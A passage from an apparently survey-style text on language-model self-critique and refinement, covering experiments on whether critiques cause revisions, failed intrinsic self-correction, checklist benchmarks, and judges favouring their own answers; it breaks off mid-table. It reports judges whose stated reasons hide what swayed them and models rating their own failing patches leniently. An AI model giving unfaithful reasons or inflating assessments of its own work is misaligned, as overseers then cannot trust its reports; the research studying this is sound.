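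*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats judging an answer as a separate ability from writing feedback that helps fix it. A builder should therefore not assume that a draft is sound because its critique is empty. It may help to ask for a score as well, and to send the draft to a person when the score is low but the critique lists no problems.

### Testing whether a critique caused the revision

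A revision can match its critique without being caused by it. The reviser also receives the task and the draft, so it might have made the same change without the critique. To find out, a researcher has to change or remove the critique and keep everything else the same.

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) sets out the version with the critique removed. Let P(G, C, R) be the performance of a loop with writer G, critic C and reviser R. The value of the critique is then

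P(G, C, R) − P(G, ∅, R),

where ∅ means that the reviser gets no critique. Both terms include a revision, so the difference doesn't give the critic credit for improvements that come from a second attempt.

Results from this kind of test vary. Madaan and colleagues found that specific feedback helped a great deal with sentiment but much less with code. Bilal and colleagues found that the critique step helped in most settings, and most of all for their smallest model. Removing the critic lowered that model's score on the standard mathematics test by 2.4 points. On a harder competition with 30 problems, adding the critic raised the score from 0% to 6.67%, a difference of only two problems.

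Saunders and colleagues found that critiques led to better summaries than direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Choosing the best of eight direct revisions seemed to work at least as well. Small models gained little from revising, with or without a critique. This differs from the pattern in *Constitutional AI*, so model size alone does not determine whether a critique is worth generating.

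Replacing a critique with a generic message tests whether the critique's content matters. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) ran this test on translating ordinary language into a formal notation for conditions over time. One version of the loop identified the error, while the other only told the model that its translation was wrong and to try again. Across four models, the informative version was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points more accurate. Both versions revealed that the answer was wrong and allowed further attempts, so the difference must come from the information about the error.

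These experiments measure average effects and do not show what caused any particular revision. To find out, a tester can change the critique and run the reviser again. Suppose the instruction in the critique of the dog-grooming program is to divide by 60, and the tester changes the number to 30. If the new program divides by 30, the reviser followed the critique. If it still divides by 60, the reviser probably worked out the conversion from the problem. The tester should run both versions several times to allow for chance.

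*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) starts with human critiques of video captions and uses language models to damage them in one way at a time, by adding false information, removing the mention of an error or removing the advice on how to fix it. This can show which property of a critique a reviser depends on most.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these editing experiments, with 12 open models. The models filled in rubrics, checklists and similar structures before answering, rather than writing critiques, and each structure implied exactly one correct answer. In a chemistry grading task, for example, a model marked each rubric item true or false and then gave the total score. The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the score again.

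They measured how often the answer agreed with the model's own structure, and how often it agreed both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure averaged 18 to 23 percentage points lower. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had the widest gap when it traced a program's execution. Its answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but agreed both before and after the edit in only 16%. It probably computed the answer from the program and ignored the edited trace.

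Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. That is a bad sign for refinement, where edits are meant to correct errors. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the model had already got the corrected cases wrong, so they may have been harder.

When the models passed the structure to a program that computed the answer, most of the gaps fell below three points. Telling the models more firmly to follow the structure gave mixed results. So it is safer to let a program apply the mechanical consequences of a critique, such as a new total after one score changes. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and tested no closed models, so the gaps may differ in current systems. A critique also leaves the reviser more freedom than a rubric with one correct total.

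A model revising its answer sometimes responds to being told it is wrong rather than to the reasons given. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), critiques led models to abandon correct answers only when the prompt also stated that the earlier answer was incorrect. Without that statement, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned any. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, but it suggests an easy check, removing the verdict from the feedback and seeing whether the critique alone still changes the answer.

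### Stated reasons and real ones

A critique may cause a revision without giving the critic's real reason for objecting. Researchers call a written reason faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tests this by inserting a word into the input. If the model's answer changes but its explanation doesn't mention the new word, the explanation is counted as unfaithful.

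In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used similar changes to test models that judge texts, a task close to a critic's. Six models compared pairs of answers and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers falsely labelled the answers, for instance as dating from 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels. With factual answers, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and it didn't mention the dates either.

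Mentioning the label did not stop it from shifting a model's choices. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual answers, but its choices shifted by 32 points. All six models are now old, and each condition had only 100 pairs, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Newer models seem to do better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, though not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a similar result for three reasoning models but used only one kind of misleading hint and one multiple-choice exam. Even when the reasoning is faithful, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step affected the answer and found that this could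 be predicted from the text reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for correct ones.

These findings apply only partly to critiques. A critic could easily object to a draft because of an irrelevant label and then give a respectable reason, as the judges did. But Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, so the written reason probably came too late to influence the choice. In a refinement loop, the critique comes before the revision. If the reviser runs as a separate call, it receives only the text of the critique, not the critic's unstated reasons. The findings therefore give more reason to doubt that a critique explains why the critic objected than to doubt that it influences the revision.

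A critic's real reason for a criticism may not matter to someone who only wants a better draft, as long as the criticism is true. But it matters a great deal to an auditor checking whether the critic treats some authors more harshly than others. Reading the critiques is unlikely to reveal this bias, so the auditor should change the author's name and compare the resulting critiques.

Builders can also tie revisions more closely to the critique. A prompt in *EnGRICH* (2026) tells the reviser to make only the changes that the critique explicitly orders, and not to fix other errors. Under that rule, the answer about shoplifting should have stayed as it was once the model had called it perfect. A person can then trace each edit to a comment, but any error that the critic missed stays in the text. Models can also fail to carry out even exact feedback, as *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) discusses,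 so it is still worth having a program list the differences between the two drafts to help a person find changes that don't match any comment.

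## Feedback from the model itself: can it find its own errors?

A loop can repair only the errors its critic finds. When one model is both writer and critic, it has no test result or outside source to check the draft against. Several papers in 2022 and 2023 reported large gains from such loops. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether those gains remained without outside help.

### The 2023 experiment

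They chose three sets of questions on which earlier papers had reported improvements:

- GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school math problems
- CommonSenseQA, with 1,221 five-option questions about everyday knowledge
- HotpotQA, with 100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to answer from memory

GPT-3.5 answered every question. GPT-4 was tested on a random 200 questions from each of the larger sets to save money, so each question accounts for half a percentage point of its score on those sets.

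The model first solved the problem and explained its reasoning. It then received the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", followed by a prompt for an improved answer. These two prompts made up one round, and the loop ran for at most two rounds. In the oracle condition, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was correct. In the intrinsic condition, the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

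| Model and condition | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, round 1 | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, round 2 | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, round 1 | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, round 2 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4, with answer key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

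GPT-4 initially got 191 of the 200 math problems right. Its score fell to 183 after one round of revision and 178 after two. When the answer key was used to keep the model from revising answers that were already right, it finished with 195. The key was used only for this, not to give feedback or correct answers.

One of the spoiled answers was about a man who eats two yogurts a day, at $5.00 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that he spends $2.50 a day and $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems in its answer, it again reached $2.50 a day, but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 because each pack lasts two days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

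GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the math problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on the common-sense questions, where the wrong options usually have some connection to the question. For example, it first answered correctly that a thrust with a sharp sword causes a puncture wound. On review, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

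### Why earlier studies found gains

Huang and colleagues traced the earlier successes to three faults in the experiments. One was using the answer key to decide when to stop the loop, as in RCI and in Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts.

A little arithmetic shows how much a key can add on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the first of five options is wrong, and a program picks at random from the other four. It will be right a quarter of the time. If it fails, it has a one-in-three chance with the remaining options, so two extra guesses succeed with probability

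1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2.

Random guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0% by guessing, compared with 85.5% by reviewing. An improvement of this kind is not evidence that a model can find its own errors.

Another fault was comparing methods that generated different numbers of answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The original study compared three debaters with a vote over three answers, although each debater had written more than one answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 math problems and counted every answer. A single answer from this version of GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time.

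| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate beat a vote over three answers by less than a point and lost to a vote over nine by more than five. Comparing the methods by number of answers favours debate, because the debaters also read each other's answers, which uses more tokens. Huang and colleagues see debate as a kind of vote in which the models themselves determine the result, so its gain over a single answer is weak evidence that they can correct themselves.

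The remaining fault was a weak first prompt. In the Self-Refine task of writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts, the first prompt consisted of examples and never stated that the sentence must use every concept, though the feedback prompt asked which concepts were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised concept coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. With the same prompts and a later GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues measured a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a line to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. Coverage reached 81.8% in a single call, then fell to 75.1% after refinement, which brought the total to seven calls.

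The clearer instruction may not explain the whole gain in this comparison, because the examples in the original prompt were single sentences and a paragraph has much more room for 30 concepts. The refinement prompts still came from the original study and may have pushed the model back towards a single sentence. Even so, much of what looked like self-correction on this task came from telling the model the requirements late.

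### Was the wording to blame?

A prompt that tells a model to find problems implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the poor results on such wording and on the temperature of 1 that Huang and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their own, more neutral prompt asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer. When asked where to find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 changed its answer from "field" to "tropical forest" with the older prompts but kept "field" with the neutral one.

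Their argument about temperature treats the review as a yes-or-no decision. Let α be the probability that the model approves its answer at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability of approval is

α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)).

If α is 0.7, the model rejects the answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches 0. A low temperature therefore makes the model less likely to reject an answer it is inclined to approve, whether that answer is right or wrong. This makes the verdict more consistent but not more accurate.

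With both changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to 76.00% with one prompt and to 76.49% with another. These gains amount to one and seven more correct answers out of 1,221. When the first answers contained no written reasoning, review raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Prompting the model to reason in its first answer gave the same 75.92% without the extra calls.

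Huang and colleagues had also tried neutral prompts at a temperature of 0. With the mildest one, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4 Turbo solved one fewer of 200 math problems. With the same prompt, the accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds. Liu and colleagues were right that leading prompts caused much of the damage, at least for GPT-3.5, but self-correction had almost no benefit even when that damage was removed.

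### Rules for a fair comparison

Much of this dispute comes from studies that test different claims under the same name. Kamoi and colleagues separate three questions, each of which needs a different experiment:

- **Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own judgement?** The same model must write and revise with the same information, and the researchers compare the revision with the first answer.
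- **Can it improve its best first answer with outside information?** The writer must also have that information, as far as it can use it, before it starts.
- **Is the final output better than other methods would produce?** The first answer can be weak, but the rival method must be strong and have a similar computing budget.

A best first answer here means one written with full effort and access to everything the correction step can use, including tools and training. A study that starts from a weaker answer is "unfair" as a test of correction, though the system may still be useful. A study that uses the answer key is "unrealistic" and cannot settle any of the three questions.

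The first prompt in *Constitutional AI* didn't tell the model to avoid harmful content, so the gains from revision cannot show that a model improves on its best attempt. The revised responses could still make good training data, which is what Bai and colleagues wanted.

Running a program after writing it counts as fair because the result is hard to use before the program exists. Fairness is harder to judge for today's coding agents, which can run parts of a program while writing the rest.

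Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a study reporting failure should use strong prompts for the correction step, name the claim it refutes, and disclose any tools it left out that a real user would have. By this standard, Huang and colleagues' result is narrower than their title, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tried several feedback prompts, but all were short and general, and detailed marking criteria might have worked better.

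In the literature up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks through prompted self-feedback under fair conditions. The few exceptions included tasks whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately, like the list of New York politicians mentioned earlier. The Chain-of-Verification method turns a long answer into short questions, one for each claim, so the critic never has to judge the whole list at once. This can remove wrong names from the list but will not find missing ones.

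They also expected self-correction to work well on puzzles with an easily checked result, such as making 24 from four numbers. When Wan and colleagues later tested that puzzle, one round of Self-Refine raised GPT-4o from 17.3% to 33.7% but lowered GPT-4o mini from 38.8% to 25.5%. o3-mini stayed at 86.7% because it spoiled as many answers as it corrected, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 33 points. An easy check helps only if the model carries it out and uses the result. For this puzzle, a few lines of code would check the answer more reliably.

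### Finding an error and fixing it

A refinement loop can fail because the critic misses the error or because the reviser cannot fix it. Final accuracy doesn't show which happened, so Kamoi and colleagues recommend measuring feedback quality directly. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) does this with 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2.

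The problems were simple and had clear answers. They included sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four types, at least three people read each solution and marked the first step that contained an error. These readers had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. For the brackets, a program did most of the marking.

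In one example, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but the final list had all four words in the right order. A flawed step does not always lead to a wrong answer, so finding errors in the steps is a different task from judging the final answer.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, and was right for 39.8% of the solutions when it judged each one as a whole and 52.9% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on every step. When it also wrote out its reasoning for each verdict, its score fell to 43.4%. That score is an average across tasks, which ranged from 90.7% on the swapped objects to 10.3% on logical deduction.

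Checking every step also caused more false alarms on solutions without an error. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because each check is another chance to report a mistake. If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless ten-step solution passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a flawless 24-step solution about 29%. More thorough checking can therefore make a loop worse if it sends sound work back for revision.

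To test repair separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the error in its solution. A program kept everything before the wrong step, sampled a different version of that step, and had the model finish the solution from there. As a control, the program did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right and the share of right answers that became wrong.

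| Task | Corrected, true location | Corrected, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Telling the model where the error was roughly doubled the number of corrections on most tasks and more than tripled it on the bracket task. This supports the claim that finding errors is the main obstacle. But most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task even with the exact location, so the title overstates how well models can correct errors once they have been located. The model also received no explanation of the error, so the experiment measured its ability to continue from a sound starting point more than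 its ability to act on a critique.

In simulations, the error finder had to be right 60 to 70% of the time before the method corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones on most tasks. GPT-4 was right less often than that on average. PaLM 2 had written all the solutions, so the other four models were checking another model's work, and their scores don't reflect any bias a model may have towards its own.

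Later work suggests that not knowing the right answer is only part of the difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a correct reference solution along with a student's wrong one, and the models still had trouble finding the first error. A student may take a different approach from the reference, so the first difference between the two solutions may not be a mistake, and the critic still has to follow the student's reasoning.

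### Thirty-four newer models

Most of this evidence comes from tests of 2023 models on short problems with one right answer. Lee and colleagues extended it in November 2025 with RefineBench, the checklist test described earlier. Its problems come from sources such as the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. They tested 34 models, including reasoning models, over five turns.

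Without feedback, the model was asked to keep improving its response, or to stop if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". In the guided condition, each request listed the checklist items that the last response had failed. GPT-4.1 marked every response against the checklist. Its verdicts matched human judgement in 90% of a sample, and experts with doctorates considered 96.1% of the sampled checklist items appropriate.

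The table gives the percentage of problems for which a response met every item.

| Model | First response | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

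No model gained more than 2.6 points without feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score and gained 1.8 points, but the share of checklist items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. It completed a few more responses while losing good material from others. DeepSeek-R1's share fell by about ten points, mostly between the second and third turns. It also used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first response. In one example, it briefly confirmed that its earlier solution was complete and didn't look for another approach.

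Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it could reason for longer, but its scores still barely rose from turn to turn. The longer reasoning improved its answers in general without making its reviews more useful.

### What guided feedback gives away

The rise from 18.7% to 98.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that the model can follow detailed instructions. It does not show that the model could have fixed those errors if it had merely noticed them, because the feedback contains the marking criteria and sometimes the answer. For example, a biology problem about mimicry asks which three of eight numbered statements are correct, and one checklist item is whether the response lists only "1, 4, and 8". In the guided condition, a program turns failed items into instructions, so a model that failed this item would be told the answer.

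Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% without feedback, 75.8% when it could see the whole checklist but not which items it had failed, and 94.7% with guided feedback. Knowing the criteria therefore accounted for about 44 points of the gain, and being told which ones the response had missed accounted for only about 19. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding gains were about 44 and 22 points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The figures suggest, more specifically, that the models mostly lacked the standard their answers were judged by. Once they had the standard, they found and repaired many of their own failures. Lacking it is partly a real weakness, since a good lawyer would know which issues an exam answer should cover. But some checklist items depend on how the reference answer happens to approach the problem, and models can't discover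 those through self-criticism.

Under Kamoi and colleagues' rules, the condition without feedback fairly tests a model's own judgement, while guided refinement is closer to using an answer key. To measure what revision adds when the criteria are available, researchers should give the model the checklist before it writes its first draft, then compare that draft with the revised response.

The partly guided condition, in which feedback covers only half of the checklist, is probably closer to ordinary use, where a person mentions the two or three faults they noticed. Models made little progress on the half that the feedback left out, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is sound.

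### Where self-review did help

Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench, but it clearly improved its answers over several turns on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lee and colleagues point out that it could already solve many of those problems on the first attempt. On an easier set of math problems, models had little room to improve.

Wan and colleagues measured small and uneven gains on the same competition. After one round of Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 63.3% to 70.0% on the 2025 problems but fell from 80.0% to 76.7% on the 2024 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so the 2025 rise was a net gain of two, with the model correcting six answers and spoiling four. A model that can often solve a problem will sometimes succeed on a second attempt without finding its original mistake, so these gains need to be compared with a vote over the same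 number of attempts.

Some models also improved in law. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, although GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in mathematics. RefineBench has about 140 law problems, so the largest of these gains is about 11 problems. A legal essay has to cover many separate issues, and rereading the draft may reveal one it left out, much as it can with a list of required words.

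The 34 models tested on RefineBench are all now well behind the best available. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any of them, gained five points from Self-Refine on expert-level exam questions in Qin and colleagues' tests. That is more than any of the 34 gained without feedback, but the questions and marking were different, so the larger gain may not be due to the newer model.

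## When the writer is also the judge: authorship bias and inflated scores

A critic can miss an error because it doesn't know enough to recognise it. When the critic also wrote the draft, its verdict may depend on other things too, such as whose text it is and where the text appears in the conversation. Researchers have separated three effects of this kind:

- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above comparable answers by others.
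- Self-attribution bias is a more favourable rating of the same text when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier turn.
- The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own turn when it does correct the same error in a user's message.

A test of self-preference has to compare different texts, so differences in quality can distort the results. Self-attribution bias and the blind spot are easier to isolate because researchers can move the same text from one turn to another.

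### Preferring its own answers

If a model picks its own answer in 60% of comparisons, it may be biased, or it may write better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) separates these explanations by comparing each judge's choices with those of a panel of three other strong models. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, preferring its own in 52.3% of cases when the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases, so comparing the two models' choices without the panel would have suggested that Qwen favored itself.

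By this measure, large models are less biased than small ones, but the figures for the smallest models may reflect poor judgement more than bias. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. A judge that guesses will pick its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 10% of comparisons, guessing alone produces a gap of 40 points.

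Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before asking models to choose between answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 other models scores out of 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. To allow for general tastes in style, the researchers subtracted how often the model picked a designated answer when both came from other models.

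LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Self-preference therefore varies by model, and a builder has to measure it for the one in use. The exact figures are less certain, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so many of the "equal" pairs may not have been equal.

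Authorship bias is most harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* with multiple-choice questions about long passages. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than other models' in 73% of comparisons, but they were actually better in 66%. The stronger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy fell more steeply when their own answer was wrong and the other was right.

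This result and the finding that larger models are less biased use different measures, so they may not conflict. A strong model makes fewer mistakes as a judge, which brings its choices closer to a panel's. When it gets a question wrong, though, it may have high confidence in the wrong answer and choose it again, whoever wrote it. A preference for its own text is then hard to distinguish from a repeated mistake.

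Self-preference matters most in a loop where the model compares its own draft with text from another source, such as a person's edit. If the model wrote both the draft and the revision, a bias toward its own style gives neither a clear advantage.

### The same code in a different turn

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The models used a ten-point scale to rate how likely each patch was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests determined whether the patch worked.

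The researchers presented the patches in three ways:

- In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, with no stated author.
- In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

They measured the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

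When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where a user presented the patch, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply that contained it. GPT-5 therefore misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of passing and failing patches in the baseline, and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn condition. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which is especially harmful in a refinement loop because failing drafts are the ones that need another round.

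When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier work. So the bias arose mainly when a model rated text it had actually written, and Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers. Naming the author in the prompt had little effect. In a related code-review test, ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the patch was attributed to the judge, to another model or to nobody.

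A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the critic on stored patches from another model. That test would give a figure of 0.99, but the critic could do noticeably worse on its own patches in use. The test should therefore use drafts that the model has just written, in the same conversation format as the finished system.

The format also differs between the loops described earlier. Self-Refine places the draft in a new feedback prompt, while Huang and colleagues asked for a review as the next question in the same conversation. A follow-up question is easy to implement and can take less compute because the system reuses its processing of the earlier text, but the review may be more lenient.

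### Errors it would correct for someone else

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models leave errors in their own answers that they are able to correct. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 equals, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with the answer 3. The model ends its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, the same model explains that the answer is 2.

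The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in these two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

One version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, recovered from 55.6% of errors in a user's message and 36.3% of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 36.3/55.6, or about 35%. A blind spot of 0% means the model recovers equally often in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from errors in its own turn.

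The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school math solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that other models had made. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models could often correct these errors, since they did so when a user appeared to have made them.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn. The last column is for a reasoning model based on the same model, or the same model with reasoning turned on.

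| Model | No prompt | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" often introduce a correction, but more than half of the examples in common instruction-training sets contain none of them. In two large collections of reasoning examples, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot was 76% smaller after the model was trained on 5,306 reasoning examples. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

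The 64.5% figure comes from errors the experimenter planted, so it does not show that models overlook two-thirds of the errors they could fix in ordinary use. When models saw their own real errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They either lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or still failed to apply it. Kang and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models rarely correct a wrong answer later in the same reasoning, even though they do well on planted errors.

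The benchmark also tests unprompted correction. A refinement loop separately prompts the model to look for problems, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait". The blind spot therefore better explains why a model leaves an error in a single answer than why a critique fails. Because every sample contains an error, the results also cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

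### A test that found no bias

If a model defends its work because it wrote it, the model should also reject good corrections to that work. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested for this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or adding a postscript. Models wrote drafts, and the program selected the ones that broke an instruction. For each, it confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault without breaking any other instruction.

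The author model then accepted or rejected the edit in the conversation where it had written the draft. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation. Neither was told that a program had approved it. The table shows the share of good edits that each model rejected across 85 drafts.

| Author | Rejected by the author | Rejected by another model |
|---|---|---|
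| GPT-4o mini | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Overall, authors rejected good edits slightly less often than other models did. The difference was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so it could be due to chance. A smaller test with two models found no difference.

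Guey and Bougault point out a weakness in the comparison. All four author models rejected about 15% of the edits, while the other models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The gaps therefore mostly reflect how strict the comparison model was. A cleaner design would have the same model judge the edit in both conditions, or use every other model as a comparison. The study also left out the strongest models because they make too few errors on these instructions.

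Another model classified 38 of the 39 reasons that authors gave for rejecting a good edit as objections to a flaw. One author objected that an edit added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. The program checked only the listed instructions, so some of these objections may have been right. Stated reasons can also differ from real ones, so they are weak evidence that the authors were impartial.

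These results need not contradict the evidence of bias, because the tasks differ. GPT-5 had to decide whether a whole patch would work, which meant looking for faults that nobody had pointed out. In the editing test, the authors only had to accept or reject a specific change to a short text, which left less room for a generous reading. Authorship may interfere more with finding a fault than with accepting a proposed repair.

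The measures differ as well. A rating can rise by a point without changing a yes-or-no decision, so a test that counts decisions could miss a bias that shows up in scores. The editing test also offered only good edits, so it could not show whether authors approve faulty drafts too readily, which is the failure Khullar and colleagues found. Because the studies also used different models, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

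### Fresh contexts, other judges and disguises

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation and give the critic the draft without the exchange that produced it. The code test used this setup as its baseline, and GPT-5 separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly. The evidence from a broader experiment was weaker.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in four ways. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

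| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
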